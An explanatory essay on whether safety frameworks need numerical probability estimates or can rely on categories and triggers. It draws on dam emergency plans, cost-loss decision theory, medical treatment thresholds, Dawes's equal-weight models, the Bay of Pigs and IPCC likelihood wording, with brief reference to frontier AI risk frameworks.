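# Do organisational safety frameworks need numerical risk estimates, or is structure enough?

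## What do safety frameworks consist of, and what does the claim say?

A safety framework is a set of written rules that an organisation follows to manage a danger. The rules cover what staff should watch, when they should act, what they should do and who is responsible. Dam owners, defence ministries, hospitals and nuclear regulators use such frameworks, and companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have published their own since 2023.

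Some safety frameworks are based on a calculated probability of harm. In many others, staff put a hazard into a category such as green, amber or "High" without calculating a probability, and the category determines what happens next. People who work on safety disagree about whether categories are enough. Some think clear rules get people to act in time, and estimates of rare disasters are too poor to add much. Others think a category without a number hides how much danger the organisation has accepted.

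### Hazard, severity, probability and risk

The Society for Risk Analysis (2018) publishes a glossary of the field's terms. Its committee of eleven specialists thought it unrealistic to agree on a single set of definitions, because earlier attempts had failed, so the glossary lists seven definitions of "risk" alone. Hazard and severity are easier to define. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as the water behind a dam, a toxic chemical or a pathogen. Severity is the size of the harm.

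Probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely something is, and it has two common readings. On the frequentist reading, it is the share of occasions on which an event would happen if the same situation were repeated endlessly. On the subjective reading, it is a person's degree of belief. In the Society's example, someone who gives an event a probability of 0.1 is as unsure of it as of drawing a red ball from an urn in which 10% of the balls are red. The difference matters for a particular dam, which fails at most once. Nobody can count how often it fails, but an engineer can still hold a subjective probability that it will fail this year.

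Risk puts probability and severity together. The UK's product safety regulator, in the Office for Product Safety and Standards' *OPSS Risk Lexicon*, treats it as a function of the level of a hazard and the likelihood that the hazard causes harm. In calculations the function is usually a product, the expected loss. One version in the Society's glossary has three factors:

expected loss = P(hazard occurs) × P(exposure, given the hazard) × expected damage, given both

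A hypothetical chemical store has a 0.02 chance of a leak in a year, a 0.5 chance that people are inside when it leaks, and an average of three injuries if they are. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.03 injuries a year. A one-in-100,000 yearly chance of 3,000 injuries has the same expected loss, but few people would manage the two dangers in the same way. The Society also cautions that expected loss can be informative only for large populations and for the risk to an individual, and that no such measure is the risk itself.

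Official usage doesn't require risk to be a number. The US Department of Energy's *Risk*, an entry in its list of definitions, allows a "quantitative or qualitative expression" of possible harm. So an organisation that sorts its hazards into colours is assessing risk in the ordinary sense of the term, and the question is whether it does this well.

### The parts of a framework

A hypothetical earth dam has a gauge at the foot of its wall that measures how much water seeps through, as some always does. The owner's engineers have painted a line on the gauge. The dam's status is green while seepage stays below the line and amber when it rises above it. At amber, a named engineer must lower the reservoir. Nobody has estimated how likely the dam is to fail. The plan has six parts, and it is easiest to see what each one does by imagining the plan without it.

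| Part | In the dam plan | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Status label | Amber | Everyone who hears the gauge reading has to work out alone what it means |
| Criterion | Seepage above the painted line counts as amber | Two inspectors can read the same gauge and choose different colours |
| Trigger | A change to amber requires action | The colour is a remark about the dam, and nobody has to do anything |
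| Response | Lower the reservoir | Staff have to think of a remedy during the emergency |
| Owner | One named engineer | Each engineer can assume that a colleague is dealing with it |
| Review date | A fixed day each year | The line stays put while the dam ages |

An organisation can have a criterion without a trigger, though people tend to treat the two as one because the same painted line serves as both at this dam. If an organisation has careful criteria for its colours but attaches no duty to any of them, it has little more than a reporting system.

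Real dam plans look much like this. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *Emergency Action Planning* describes an emergency action plan as a written document that identifies the incidents that could lead to an emergency, the areas at risk and the actions planned in advance. The owner must develop, maintain and practise the plan. An example table from the Colorado Department of Natural Resources (2012) puts new seepage in or near a dam at level 1, and lists new seepage that is cloudy or increasing separately. The Iowa Department of Natural Resources includes lowering the reservoir in its guidance on responding to dam emergencies.

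The fullest counterpart is the *Emergency Action Plan Content Requirements* (2024), which governs emergency plans for dams run by the Bureau of Reclamation, a US federal agency. Every plan must have four emergency levels, each of which requires notifying the public safety agencies downstream. At Level 1 those agencies go on standby, at Level 2 they consider warning the public, and at Level 3 they consider evacuation. Level 4 means that the structure has failed or that catastrophic flows threaten people below it. Local staff write the "initiating conditions" for each level, which must cover structural threats including seepage and cracks. The plan must also contain checklists for each role and name the positions with authority to activate it. Staff work through seven steps: detection, activation, classification, notification, intervention, re-evaluation and termination.

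None of these levels has a probability attached, but their wording still refers to likelihood. The Bureau describes the condition of a structure at successive levels as "elevated risk", "high risk" and "very high risk", and Level 3 covers a "likely" impending failure. An engineer who chooses between Level 2 and Level 3 is therefore judging how probable failure is, without giving a number. The inspector of the invented dam doesn't have to make that judgement, because the inspector only has to look at a line.

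### Four meanings of quantification

Someone who complains that a framework "isn't quantified" could mean that it lacks any one of four things, and a framework can have one of these without the others.

The invented dam has a measured indicator. An indicator is an observed quantity, such as a pressure, a fault count or a test score, and is not itself a probability of harm. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the organisation SaferAI, distinguishes Key Risk Indicators, which measure danger, from Key Control Indicators, which measure protection. A Key Risk Indicator might be an AI model's score on a dangerous task, while a Key Control Indicator might be the success rate of the safeguards around that model. Someone still has to work out what these measurements imply about harm.

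A probability estimate goes further and puts a number on how likely the harm is. For example, an inspector might say that a certain pipeline has a 3% chance of leaking within a year. The estimate needn't involve any modelling, since the inspector may be reporting a degree of belief.

In quantitative risk assessment, analysts model an accident as a series of steps, give each step a probability and combine the probabilities. Campos and colleagues describe two kinds of diagram that the nuclear and aviation industries use for this. An event tree traces the possible consequences of something going wrong, while a fault tree traces a failure back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. For a dam, the steps might be that seepage carries soil out of the wall, the resulting channel widens, inspectors miss it, the wall gives way and people downstream don't get out in time.

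Another component is the tolerance limit, the highest risk that an organisation or regulator says it will accept. Campos and colleagues give the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, whose limit for catastrophic failure conditions is less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,155 years of continuous flying. For AI, they suggest a limit of the form "no more than a 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Checking whether the actual risk is within such a limit requires an estimate of that risk.

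The dam plan has a measured indicator and no probability estimate, risk model or tolerance limit. (A numeral can also be just a name. The Bureau of Reclamation's Level 4 is worse than its Level 2, but nobody means that it is twice as bad.)

Campos and colleagues join these four things in a way that matters to the dispute. They start with a tolerance limit. They then use a risk model to work out, for any given reading on the danger indicator, how strong the safeguards must be to keep the risk under that limit. This gives a list of paired thresholds of the form "if the AI model scores this high, the safeguards must work this well". Staff who apply the list see triggers and responses, much as the dam's inspector does, because somebody has already used the probabilities to set the thresholds.

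So a framework can look purely structural in daily use and still depend on estimates. At the dam, too, somebody had to choose where to paint the line. If the engineers put it a little above the highest reading from past wet winters, they relied on judgement rather than a probability estimate, and the plan can only be as good as that judgement.

A number also doesn't have to be precise. "Between 1 and 10%" is a probability estimate, and often a useful one. If the tolerance limit is 20%, the whole range is below it, so the estimate is precise enough to decide. If the limit is 5%, the range includes it, so more investigation could change the decision. Many objections to quantification are objections to false precision, such as an estimate of 3.7% with no grounds for the decimal, and a range avoids that. But ranges widen quickly in a risk model. If an accident needs two steps, and each has a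 probability of 1 to 10% (the second given that the first has happened), the accident has a probability between 0.01% and 1%, a hundredfold range.

### The claim and the opposing view

The claim that structure is enough has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that structure can produce useful action without anyone estimating the probability of harm. The strong form is that, once a good structure is in place, estimates add too little to justify the effort of making them. Examples of checklists that worked without estimates can establish the weak form but not the strong one, which requires comparing how the same organisation would do with and without estimates.

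The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) proposes something close to the weak form. A developer commits in advance that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place. Someone can support such commitments and still want probabilities. Campos and colleagues, for example, use the same if-then form for their paired thresholds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* provides a more everyday case for the weak form. Yudkowsky accepts the laws of probability but doubts that people should always invent a number, calculate with it and adopt the result as their decision. One commenter on the post points out that a fielder catches a ball by moving so that its apparent direction stays constant, a rule that works without probabilities. Another replies to Yudkowsky that having to pick a number is good discipline because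 it exposes errors in one's reasoning, provided one is willing to revise the number afterwards.

Alexander (2013), in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*, takes this reply further. Suppose someone guesses that a new kind of computer has a 5% chance of breaking down each month, and the true figure is 20%. The guess is wrong by a factor of four, but it still correctly implies that a breakdown is fairly unlikely in any given month. This is a decent argument that a rough number is better than no information. But a safety framework already has some information behind it, and Alexander recognises that the harder comparison is with people's ordinary judgement. He thinks invented numbers are often better than that too, because intuition can be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but he would still use intuition to check calculations that reach absurd conclusions.

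The opposing view is that unquantified labels mislead people as well as leaving information out. If the town below the dam grows from 200 people to 2,000 while the gauge, the line and the colours stay the same, green then covers about ten times the expected loss of life. Campos and colleagues worry about a similar drift in AI, where a developer with no stated tolerance limit could let risk rise as its models become more capable and its safeguards less adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that such a developer still has a limit in practice, because its choice of safeguards fixes how much risk it accepts. Outsiders have trouble scrutinising that limit because it isn't written down.

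A defender of structure can reasonably answer that the review date is there to catch changes like the town's growth. A reviewer who asks what has changed downstream will notice 1,800 new residents without calculating anything. But the reviewer can't easily tell from the colours how far to move the line in response. A review also might not tighten the rules. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation* (2021) is a procedure for judging whether a military system is safe enough. It warns project staff that criteria are partly subjective, especially qualitative ones, and that a team which fails to meet them may be tempted to change the criteria first.

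That procedure also shows that an organisation can use numerical estimates for some hazards and not others. For common hazards such as electrocution or work at height, the Ministry has its teams start with established good practice. Where good practice doesn't cover a hazard, they must analyse it, which can include weighing the cost of a safety measure against a monetary value for each death prevented. The Ministry suggests about £1 million, but concedes that no authoritative guidance exists. Its position is compatible with the weak form of the claim but not the strong one.

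### Action and the right action

"Useful action" can mean that a framework gets people to act when they would otherwise have waited, or that it gets them to take the right action, with effort in proportion to the danger. Suppose the dam's gauge crosses the line three times in ten years and the engineer lowers the reservoir each time. The structure has caused action, but the dam might have been safe all three times, and the money lost with the water might have done more good repairing another dam.

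Evidence about whether a plan changes what people do is fairly easy to collect. An investigator can check the records to see how often a trigger occurred, whether the owner carried out the response and how long it took, and can compare the results with similar sites that have no such plan. It helps to look at occasions when the response was expensive or the managers were in a hurry, because they show whether people follow the plan when it is hard to do so.

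Evidence about whether an action was right has to include how much harm it prevented, how many alarms were false, and what else the same effort could have achieved. Dam failures are so rare that a single owner may never learn any of this from experience, but hospitals treat enough patients for a trial to compare deaths and complications with and without a checklist. Even a successful trial would support only the weak form of the claim, unless it also included hospitals that used the checklist together with risk estimates.

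A good test of the strong form of the claim would give two groups of staff the same framework, supply probability estimates to only one group, and check whether the estimates improved decisions enough to justify the work of producing them. The result would depend heavily on calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If events that analysts rate at 10% happen about a tenth of the time, the estimates can help an organisation decide how much effort each danger deserves, but if those events happen half the time, the estimates could make decisions worse. The objection that labels mislead needs separate evidence, such as two managers taking "High" to mean very different probabilities, or a risk matrix (a grid that assigns a colour to each combination of likelihood and severity categories) giving the smaller of two risks the more urgent colour.

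## Which decisions need a number, and which need only a category?

How much a probability estimate can improve a decision depends on the decision. A dam owner might have to decide whether to lower the water in one reservoir, which of two dams to repair first, or whether to pay for another survey. The chance of failure matters in each case, but sometimes the owner only needs to know whether it is above a certain level. A simple model from decision theory helps identify those cases.

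### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have used the cost-loss model since the 1920s to study what forecasts are worth to the people who receive them. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson explains it using the example of someone who can pay to protect something against bad weather. The precaution costs C. If bad weather comes and the person hasn't taken the precaution, they lose L. The model assumes the precaution prevents the whole loss.

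Let p be the probability of the bad weather. Someone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't take it pays L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages pL. So the precaution is cheaper on average when

C < pL, which is the same as p > C/L

The ratio C/L is therefore the probability above which it pays to act. Richardson lists real ratios, including 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A road authority with a ratio of 0.125 should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 12.5%. When the chance is only just above that, no ice will form on most nights and the grit will be wasted, but gritting is still the cheaper policy.

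Suppose that, at the hypothetical earth dam with a painted line on its gauge, lowering the reservoir costs £1 million in lost water and a failure would cost £50 million. The threshold probability of failure, above which lowering the reservoir is worthwhile, is 1/50, or 2%.

The rule still works when some of its assumptions change. If the precaution can prevent only part of the loss, Richardson replaces L with that part. If lowering the reservoir would save only £25 million of the £50 million, the owner's threshold would be 4%. Richardson also thinks most users of forecasts probably dread a large loss out of proportion to its size, and people who do should act at lower probabilities. If losing £50 million would bankrupt the owner, who therefore counts it as £100 million, the threshold falls to 1%.

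Fear of large losses can greatly lower the threshold at which an organisation should issue a warning. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) models a hazard that occurs on about one day in 30 and costs a tenth of the potential loss to guard against. A moderately skilled warning system minimises the average loss if it raises false alarms on 8% of the days without the hazard, but minimises the losses of an unusually bad month if it raises them on 23% of those days. The gap between the two rates grows as the hazard becomes rarer. An organisation that manages rare disasters therefore has to decide whether to reduce its average loss or its worst losses before it can derive a threshold.

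Doctors use the same rule in a different notation. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the formula that the physicians Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975. A doctor who can't do any more tests should treat a patient when the probability of disease is above

1 / (1 + B/H)

B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. In the dam example, H is the £1 million the owner wastes if the dam would have held, and B is the £49 million the owner saves if it would have failed. The formula gives 1/(1 + 49), which is 2% again.

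### When a category is enough

To follow the rule, the owner only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 2%. A category is therefore enough when the best action is the same for every probability in it. If every large dam with a red label has a 10% to 40% chance of failing, the owner should lower the reservoir at all of them, and learning that one dam's chance is 17% wouldn't change that decision.

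Richardson points out that people who use probability forecasts for yes-or-no decisions end up with categories anyway. They choose a cut-off and treat every forecast above it as a "yes", whether it is just over or far above. So the important choice in using categories is where to set their boundaries.

If amber covers probabilities from 1 to 10%, the large dam's 2% threshold falls inside the category, so the right response to an amber rating depends on whether the probability is above or below 2%.

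| Chance of failure | Expected loss if the owner does nothing | Wasted by lowering the reservoir | Lost by not lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £0.5 million | £0.5 million | nothing |
| 2% | £1 million | nothing | nothing |
| 5% | £2.5 million | nothing | £1.5 million |
| 10% | £5 million | nothing | £4 million |

An owner who always acts on amber wastes at most £0.5 million in expectation, when the dam is at the bottom of the range, whereas one who never acts can lose up to £4 million. If amber dams were spread evenly between 1 and 10%, always acting would waste an average of about £28,000 per dam and never acting would lose about £1.8 million. This is a fairly strong point in favour of structure, because even a badly placed boundary does little damage here if the response is cautious.

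Moving the boundary to 2% removes both errors. The owner then lowers the reservoir at every dam above 2% (amber) and leaves the rest (green) alone. To set the boundary there, the engineers need at least a good guess at which gauge reading goes with a 2% chance of failure.

The boundary matters less when precautions are cheap. If the same protection cost £5,000 instead of £1 million, the threshold would be 0.01%, and every amber dam's risk would be at least a hundred times that.

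### Why one scale can't serve every dam

A second, smaller dam would cause £10 million of damage if it failed, and lowering its reservoir also costs £1 million, so its threshold is 10%. If the owner uses the large dam's boundary and acts at 2%, spending the £1 million reduces the expected loss by just £0.2 million. If the owner moves the boundary to 10% to suit the small dam, the large dam's chance of failure could be just under 10% and the owner would leave it unprotected, at an expected cost of nearly £4 million.

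With two dams, an extra colour solves the problem. Green could mean a probability up to 2%, amber 2% to 10%, and red anything higher. The owner could then act at amber or red for the large dam, but only at red for the small one. But an owner with fifty dams, each with its own costs and losses, might need dozens of colours, and the scale would then effectively be a list of probabilities.

The owner could also paint a different line at each dam and let amber mean "lower this reservoir". This works well for the inspectors but less well at head office, where a manager with a list of amber dams can't tell which are at 2% and which are at 10%.

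Weather forecasts provide some evidence that this matters in practice. Richardson looked at five-day rain forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts for the winter of 2001–02. A yes-or-no forecast gave people with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 up to 40% of the savings they would have got from perfect forecasts, but it gave nothing to people with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Turning the Centre's probability forecasts into a yes or a no at a fixed cut-off of 20, 50 or 80% also helped some users much more than others. A much wider range of people benefited when each user applied their own cut-off to the same probabilities.

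That result depends on reliable probabilities, and Richardson notes that forecasters may have to correct theirs for bias first. Forecasters can do this because they find out every day whether it rained, but the owner of a few dams gets no such feedback.

### Ranking, and Dawes on equal weights

Suppose the owner has two large dams with the same amber label, one at 2% and one at 9%, and enough money to protect only one. Protecting the dam at 9% prevents an expected loss of £4.5 million, and protecting the other prevents £1 million. An owner who sees only the label and tosses a coin will pick the wrong dam half the time. Each wrong pick adds £3.5 million to the expected loss, so the coin toss adds £1.75 million on average. Both dams were on the right side of the boundary for a yes-or-no decision (one only just), but the owner needs more than the label to rank them.

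The owner might still manage without probabilities. If the dams are alike and one has much more seepage than the other, the gauges could be enough to rank them. Ranking them is harder when the losses differ. If the dam at 9% were the small one, protecting it would prevent only £0.9 million in expected losses, and the large dam at 2% should come first. The owner would have to multiply probability by loss for each dam to see this. Risk matrices use categories for this comparison, and they sometimes get the order wrong.

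However, a ranking can be good even when the arithmetic behind it is crude. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, whose *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) compared ways of predicting an outcome, such as a student's grades, from several measurements. A linear model multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results. Statisticians usually choose the weights that best fit past data. Dawes also tried giving every measurement the same weight, after standardising the measurements so that a test score of 700 wouldn't outweigh a grade average of 3.5.

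The equal weights predicted outcomes surprisingly well. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship. The fitted weights come from one part of the data, and Dawes reports how well they predicted the rest.

| What people tried to predict | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year grades of 90 Illinois students, judged by students there | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
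| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Whether 861 patients would receive a diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Equal weights beat the human judges in all three cases and the fitted weights in two, though the figure for the judges in the Oregon study is uncertain because it covers only 23 of the 111 students. One reason equal weights do well is that fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the data. Dawes estimates that researchers need 15 to 20 observations for every measurement before fitted weights do better on new cases. Another reason is that changing the weights often makes little difference to the predictions. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

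Dawes argues that experts are needed to choose what to measure and to know whether more of it is good or bad. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors knew what to look for but were poor at combining what they found into an overall judgement. They examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each biopsy and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients survived, but a statistical model that used the features they had recorded did predict survival.

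Organisations that can't estimate probabilities well can still rank risks by adding up standardised measurements. Dams, for example, fail too rarely for an owner to fit weights to a record of failures. The owner could standardise each dam's measurements of seepage, crack growth and wall settlement, add them up, and send the repair crew to the dam with the highest total.

Dawes's result lets the owner drop the precise weighting, but not numbers altogether, since the measurements and their total are still numbers. The total also isn't a probability. A good correlation doesn't show which total corresponds to a 2% chance of failure, because doubling every total, or adding ten to each, would leave the correlation the same.

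Critics at the time made a related complaint, that a correlation ignores how serious different mistakes are. Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative, such as picking the best students from a pile of applications. That answer helps an owner who has to choose between two dams, but not one who has to decide whether to lower a reservoir at all.

Another of Dawes's examples has the same limit. When 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, they were right 74% of the time on average, while predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were right 80% of the time. But half of the firms went bankrupt and the task was to say which half, whereas a dam owner does not know in advance how many dams will fail.

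### When another estimate is worth paying for

A doctor who is unsure about a diagnosis can often order a test, and an owner who is unsure about a dam can order a survey. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) work out when a test is worth doing by deriving two thresholds from the reliability and dangers of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the higher one. A test makes sense only between the two, where the result could change the treatment by enough to justify the test.

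The same reasoning applies at the large dam. Suppose a survey costs £100,000 and would reveal whether the chance of failure is 1% or 9%, which the engineers think equally likely. Without the survey their probability is 5%, so they would lower the reservoir and lose £1 million of water. With the survey, they would still lower it at 9%, but at 1% they would leave it full and accept an expected loss of £0.5 million. The expected loss with the survey therefore averages £0.75 million, a saving of £250,000, which is more than the survey costs. If the survey could only distinguish 3% from 7%, the engineers would lower the reservoir either way, so the £100,000 would be wasted however accurate the survey was.

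This gives a way to price the estimates that defenders of structure want to do without. If the owner already acts on every amber dam between 1 and 10%, a perfect estimate can save at most £0.5 million at any one dam, and about £28,000 on average if the dams are evenly spread. A risk assessment that costs more than that average isn't worth commissioning just to decide whether to lower the reservoir. For an owner choosing between the dams at 2 and 9%, an assessment is worth £1.75 million. The strong form of the claim, that estimates add too little to justify the effort, can therefore be true for some of a manager's decisions and false for others.

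This is somewhat circular, because the owner needs rough probabilities to work out whether better ones are worth buying. But rough probabilities are usually good enough for that. An owner who knows only that amber means "somewhere between 1 and 10%" can already calculate the £0.5 million limit.

### The number implied by a trigger

A critic of purely structural frameworks can object that they still imply probabilities. Lowering the reservoir at the painted line means giving up £1 million to avoid a possible loss of £50 million. On average, this makes sense only if the chance of failure at that reading is at least 2%. Leaving the reservoir full at slightly lower readings makes sense only if the chance there is no more than 2%. So wherever the engineers paint the line, they are acting as if the probability passes 2% at that point. On this view, an organisation that refuses to estimate probabilities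 still chooses one, but without examining it.

The arithmetic is right, but the engineers can estimate the probability once, when they paint the line, rather than each time. The paired thresholds that Campos and colleagues propose for AI work the same way. The engineers also may not need an exact figure. If they are confident that the chance is well below 2% at ordinary readings and well above it when the water turns cloudy, they can make cloudy water the trigger.

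It is also hard to infer from a trigger what its designers believed. The painted line fixes only the relation between the probability and the cost ratio. It would suit an owner who puts the chance of failure at 2% and the loss at £50 million, or one who puts them at 1% and £100 million. The designers may also have had other reasons for their choice. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) changes the cost-loss model so that people become less willing to obey warnings as false alarms increase, and the best threshold then depends partly on that reaction. If an owner sets the line high because staff would ignore frequent alarms, a critic who infers the probability from C/L alone will get it wrong.

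Still, the implied number is a useful check. If the engineers say the chance of failure at the painted line is closer to 0.1% than 2%, the line is probably too low. The check can also be used to compare dams. An owner who acts on the same gauge reading at the large dam and the small one is behaving as if the small dam were five times as likely to fail at that reading, or as if each pound of damage there counted five times as much. The owner may have a good reason for this, but should know what it is. I expect few owners would notice the mismatch unless someone had written down the costs and at least a rough probability for each dam.

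### Who decides how much a loss counts

The loss L usually includes more than money. For a dam above a town, most of it is people's lives, and even with an exact probability of failure, someone would still have to decide how to weigh those lives against the value of the stored water.

Djulbegovic and colleagues give a medical example in which the decision depends largely on the patient's values. Patients who have had a blood clot can go on taking an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents new clots but causes bleeding. In a trial of one such drug, 7.1% of patients on a placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% of those on the drug, a reduction of about 81%. The drug also added 4.8 percentage points to the risk of bleeding. A patient should take the drug if their probability of a new clot is above a threshold, which is the added bleeding risk multiplied by how bad a bleed is compared with a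 clot, then divided by the reduction in clots. The threshold is 5.9% (0.048/0.812) for a patient who thinks the two are equally bad, 4.4% for one who thinks a bleed is three-quarters as bad as a clot, and 0.3% for one who thinks a clot is 22 times worse than a bleed.

If three patients each have a 3% chance of another clot, the one with the last of these views should therefore take the drug and the other two should refuse it, although all three would agree about the medical facts. Djulbegovic and colleagues complain that treatment guidelines sort patients into high, intermediate and low risk without making clear how the panels calculated the thresholds. A patient who hears only "high risk, so treat" cannot know whose view of bleeding the label is based on.

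MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, traces a more general version of this argument to the philosophers Richard Rudner and, more recently, Heather Douglas. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. On this argument, an engineer who declares a dam "safe" has made a moral judgement as well as a technical one.

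Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can state a probability and leave the decision to others. Defenders of Rudner's argument answer that scientists have to choose models and data before they can produce a probability, and that mistakes at that stage can also have serious consequences. MacGillivray mostly sides with Jeffrey, arguing that analysts can run several models, show how far the answer changes, and leave the values to an explicit decision analysis. An important reason is that the seriousness of an error depends on what people might do about the risk. Overestimating a flood risk is a much less serious mistake if the response is a better evacuation plan than if it is moving a whole town. MacGillivray also criticises fixed limits, such as the one-in-a-million lifetime cancer risk that many US agencies have used, because they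 are usually arbitrary and ignore what it would cost to reduce the risk.

If MacGillivray is right, a colour that triggers an action has a disadvantage, because it mixes an estimate of the danger with a decision about how much danger to accept. Residents who learn that their dam is rated green can't tell whether the engineers think it is very unlikely to fail or the owner thinks £1 million is too much to pay.

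Dawes describes a case in which separating value judgments from factual ones helped. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would be better at stopping people from shooting back, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what they wanted from a bullet and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on those qualities: the chance of stopping someone, seriously injuring them and harming bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weigh the three, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that was better at stopping people and less likely to injure them than the one in use, and the city council accepted it.

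The experts in the Denver case rated probabilities throughout, though people sometimes remember it as a triumph of simple rules over calculation. Equal weighting replaced only the value judgement, and was itself a value judgement. The choice of weights also mattered less than it might seem, because any set of weights would have picked one of the same eight bullets. Each of the others was worse overall than some other bullet.

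All of this assumes that analysts can produce a useful probability. MacGillivray accepts that sometimes they can't. When models leave out important processes, using them to calculate a single best policy is "an act of faith rather than of science". Simple precautionary rules may then be easier to defend, especially where doing too little would probably do far more harm than doing too much, as with tsunami warnings. The cost-loss rule helps to explain why. If it costs £5,000 to prevent a £50 million loss, an official who puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% and one who puts it at 5% should both pay. If it costs £1 million, their estimates fall on either side of the 2% threshold, so they have to resolve their disagreement or find a way to decide despite it.

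## How much is lost when a probability becomes a word or a level?

In February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers in the US military, evaluated a secret plan to land about 1,000 Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. They told the Secretary of Defense that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The Chiefs had privately agreed that the chance was about 30%, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), which relies on a 1979 history by Peter Wyden. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the evaluation, later said he had expected people to take "a fair chance" as "not too good". President Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. He approved the invasion, which failed at the Bay of Pigs that April.

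The memorandum assessed a landing near the town of Trinidad, not at the Bay of Pigs, and it gives no percentage for success. The 30% comes only from Wyden's later account. The phrase "fair chance" appears in the last of the memorandum's seventeen conclusions. According to earlier conclusions, the plans for supplying the force were "marginal at best", and the Cuban army could eventually overrun the beachhead unless there was a popular uprising or large reinforcements arrived. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* treats the fair chance as conditional on significant local support within two days.

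So Kennedy's advisers could have disagreed about what had a fair chance (the invasion alone, or the invasion with Cubans rising up to help it) as well as how likely it was. Writing "30%" wouldn't have settled the first disagreement. But on either reading, Kennedy would have seen from it that the plan was more likely to fail than to succeed.

### How differently people read the same phrase

An organisation can try to prevent this kind of misunderstanding by defining its words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gives each of its likelihood phrases a numerical range. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the phrases as the IPCC intends. They showed 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report to 223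 volunteers recruited at the University of Illinois. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best guess of the probability the IPCC meant, along with the lowest and highest plausible values.

Some volunteers saw only the sentences, while others could click a button at any time to open the IPCC's table of definitions. The researchers counted a reading as consistent if the volunteer's lowest and highest values were both inside the official range.

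| Phrase | Official meaning | Consistent readings without the table | Consistent readings with the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 5% | 8% |

This was a strict test, and most of the other readings overlapped with the official range. Still, about 30% of readings without the table, and 27% with it, fell entirely outside that range. Volunteers also read the phrases as closer to the middle of the scale than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" to mean something less likely and "very unlikely" something more likely.

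The results for the two negative phrases may be somewhat exaggerated. To get enough examples, the researchers rewrote four of the IPCC's sentences, and three of these contain double negatives, such as a statement that heat waves are "very unlikely" not to become more frequent. The double negatives may have confused some volunteers, but they don't explain the poor results for "very likely".

The pattern also appears outside Illinois. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the work with 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University's account of the study, most participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each phrase, the share of correct readings doubled for the most extreme phrases.

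Safety frameworks can easily apply this. If "High" means a 10 to 40% chance of failure, the range should appear next to the word every time, because few people benefit from a definition at the back of the document. This matters most for frameworks whose levels use ordinary language. The Bureau of Reclamation's Level 3, for instance, covers a "likely" impending failure of a dam, so two engineers who agree about the dam could still choose different levels. Budescu and colleagues also cite earlier work by Patt and Schrag, who found that people interpret the same phrase differently depending on how severe the event is. The same staff may therefore mean different probabilities by one word when they apply it to a minor leak and to the collapse of the dam wall.

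### The Brier score

Even if everyone memorised the definitions, a level would still not show where in its range the estimate was. Measuring that loss requires scoring probabilities against what happened, usually with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Friedman and colleagues give the example of someone who forecast a 60% chance that Bashar al-Assad would lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2017. The forecast would score (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if he lost it and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if he stayed. Someone who knows nothing can always answer 50% and score 0.25.

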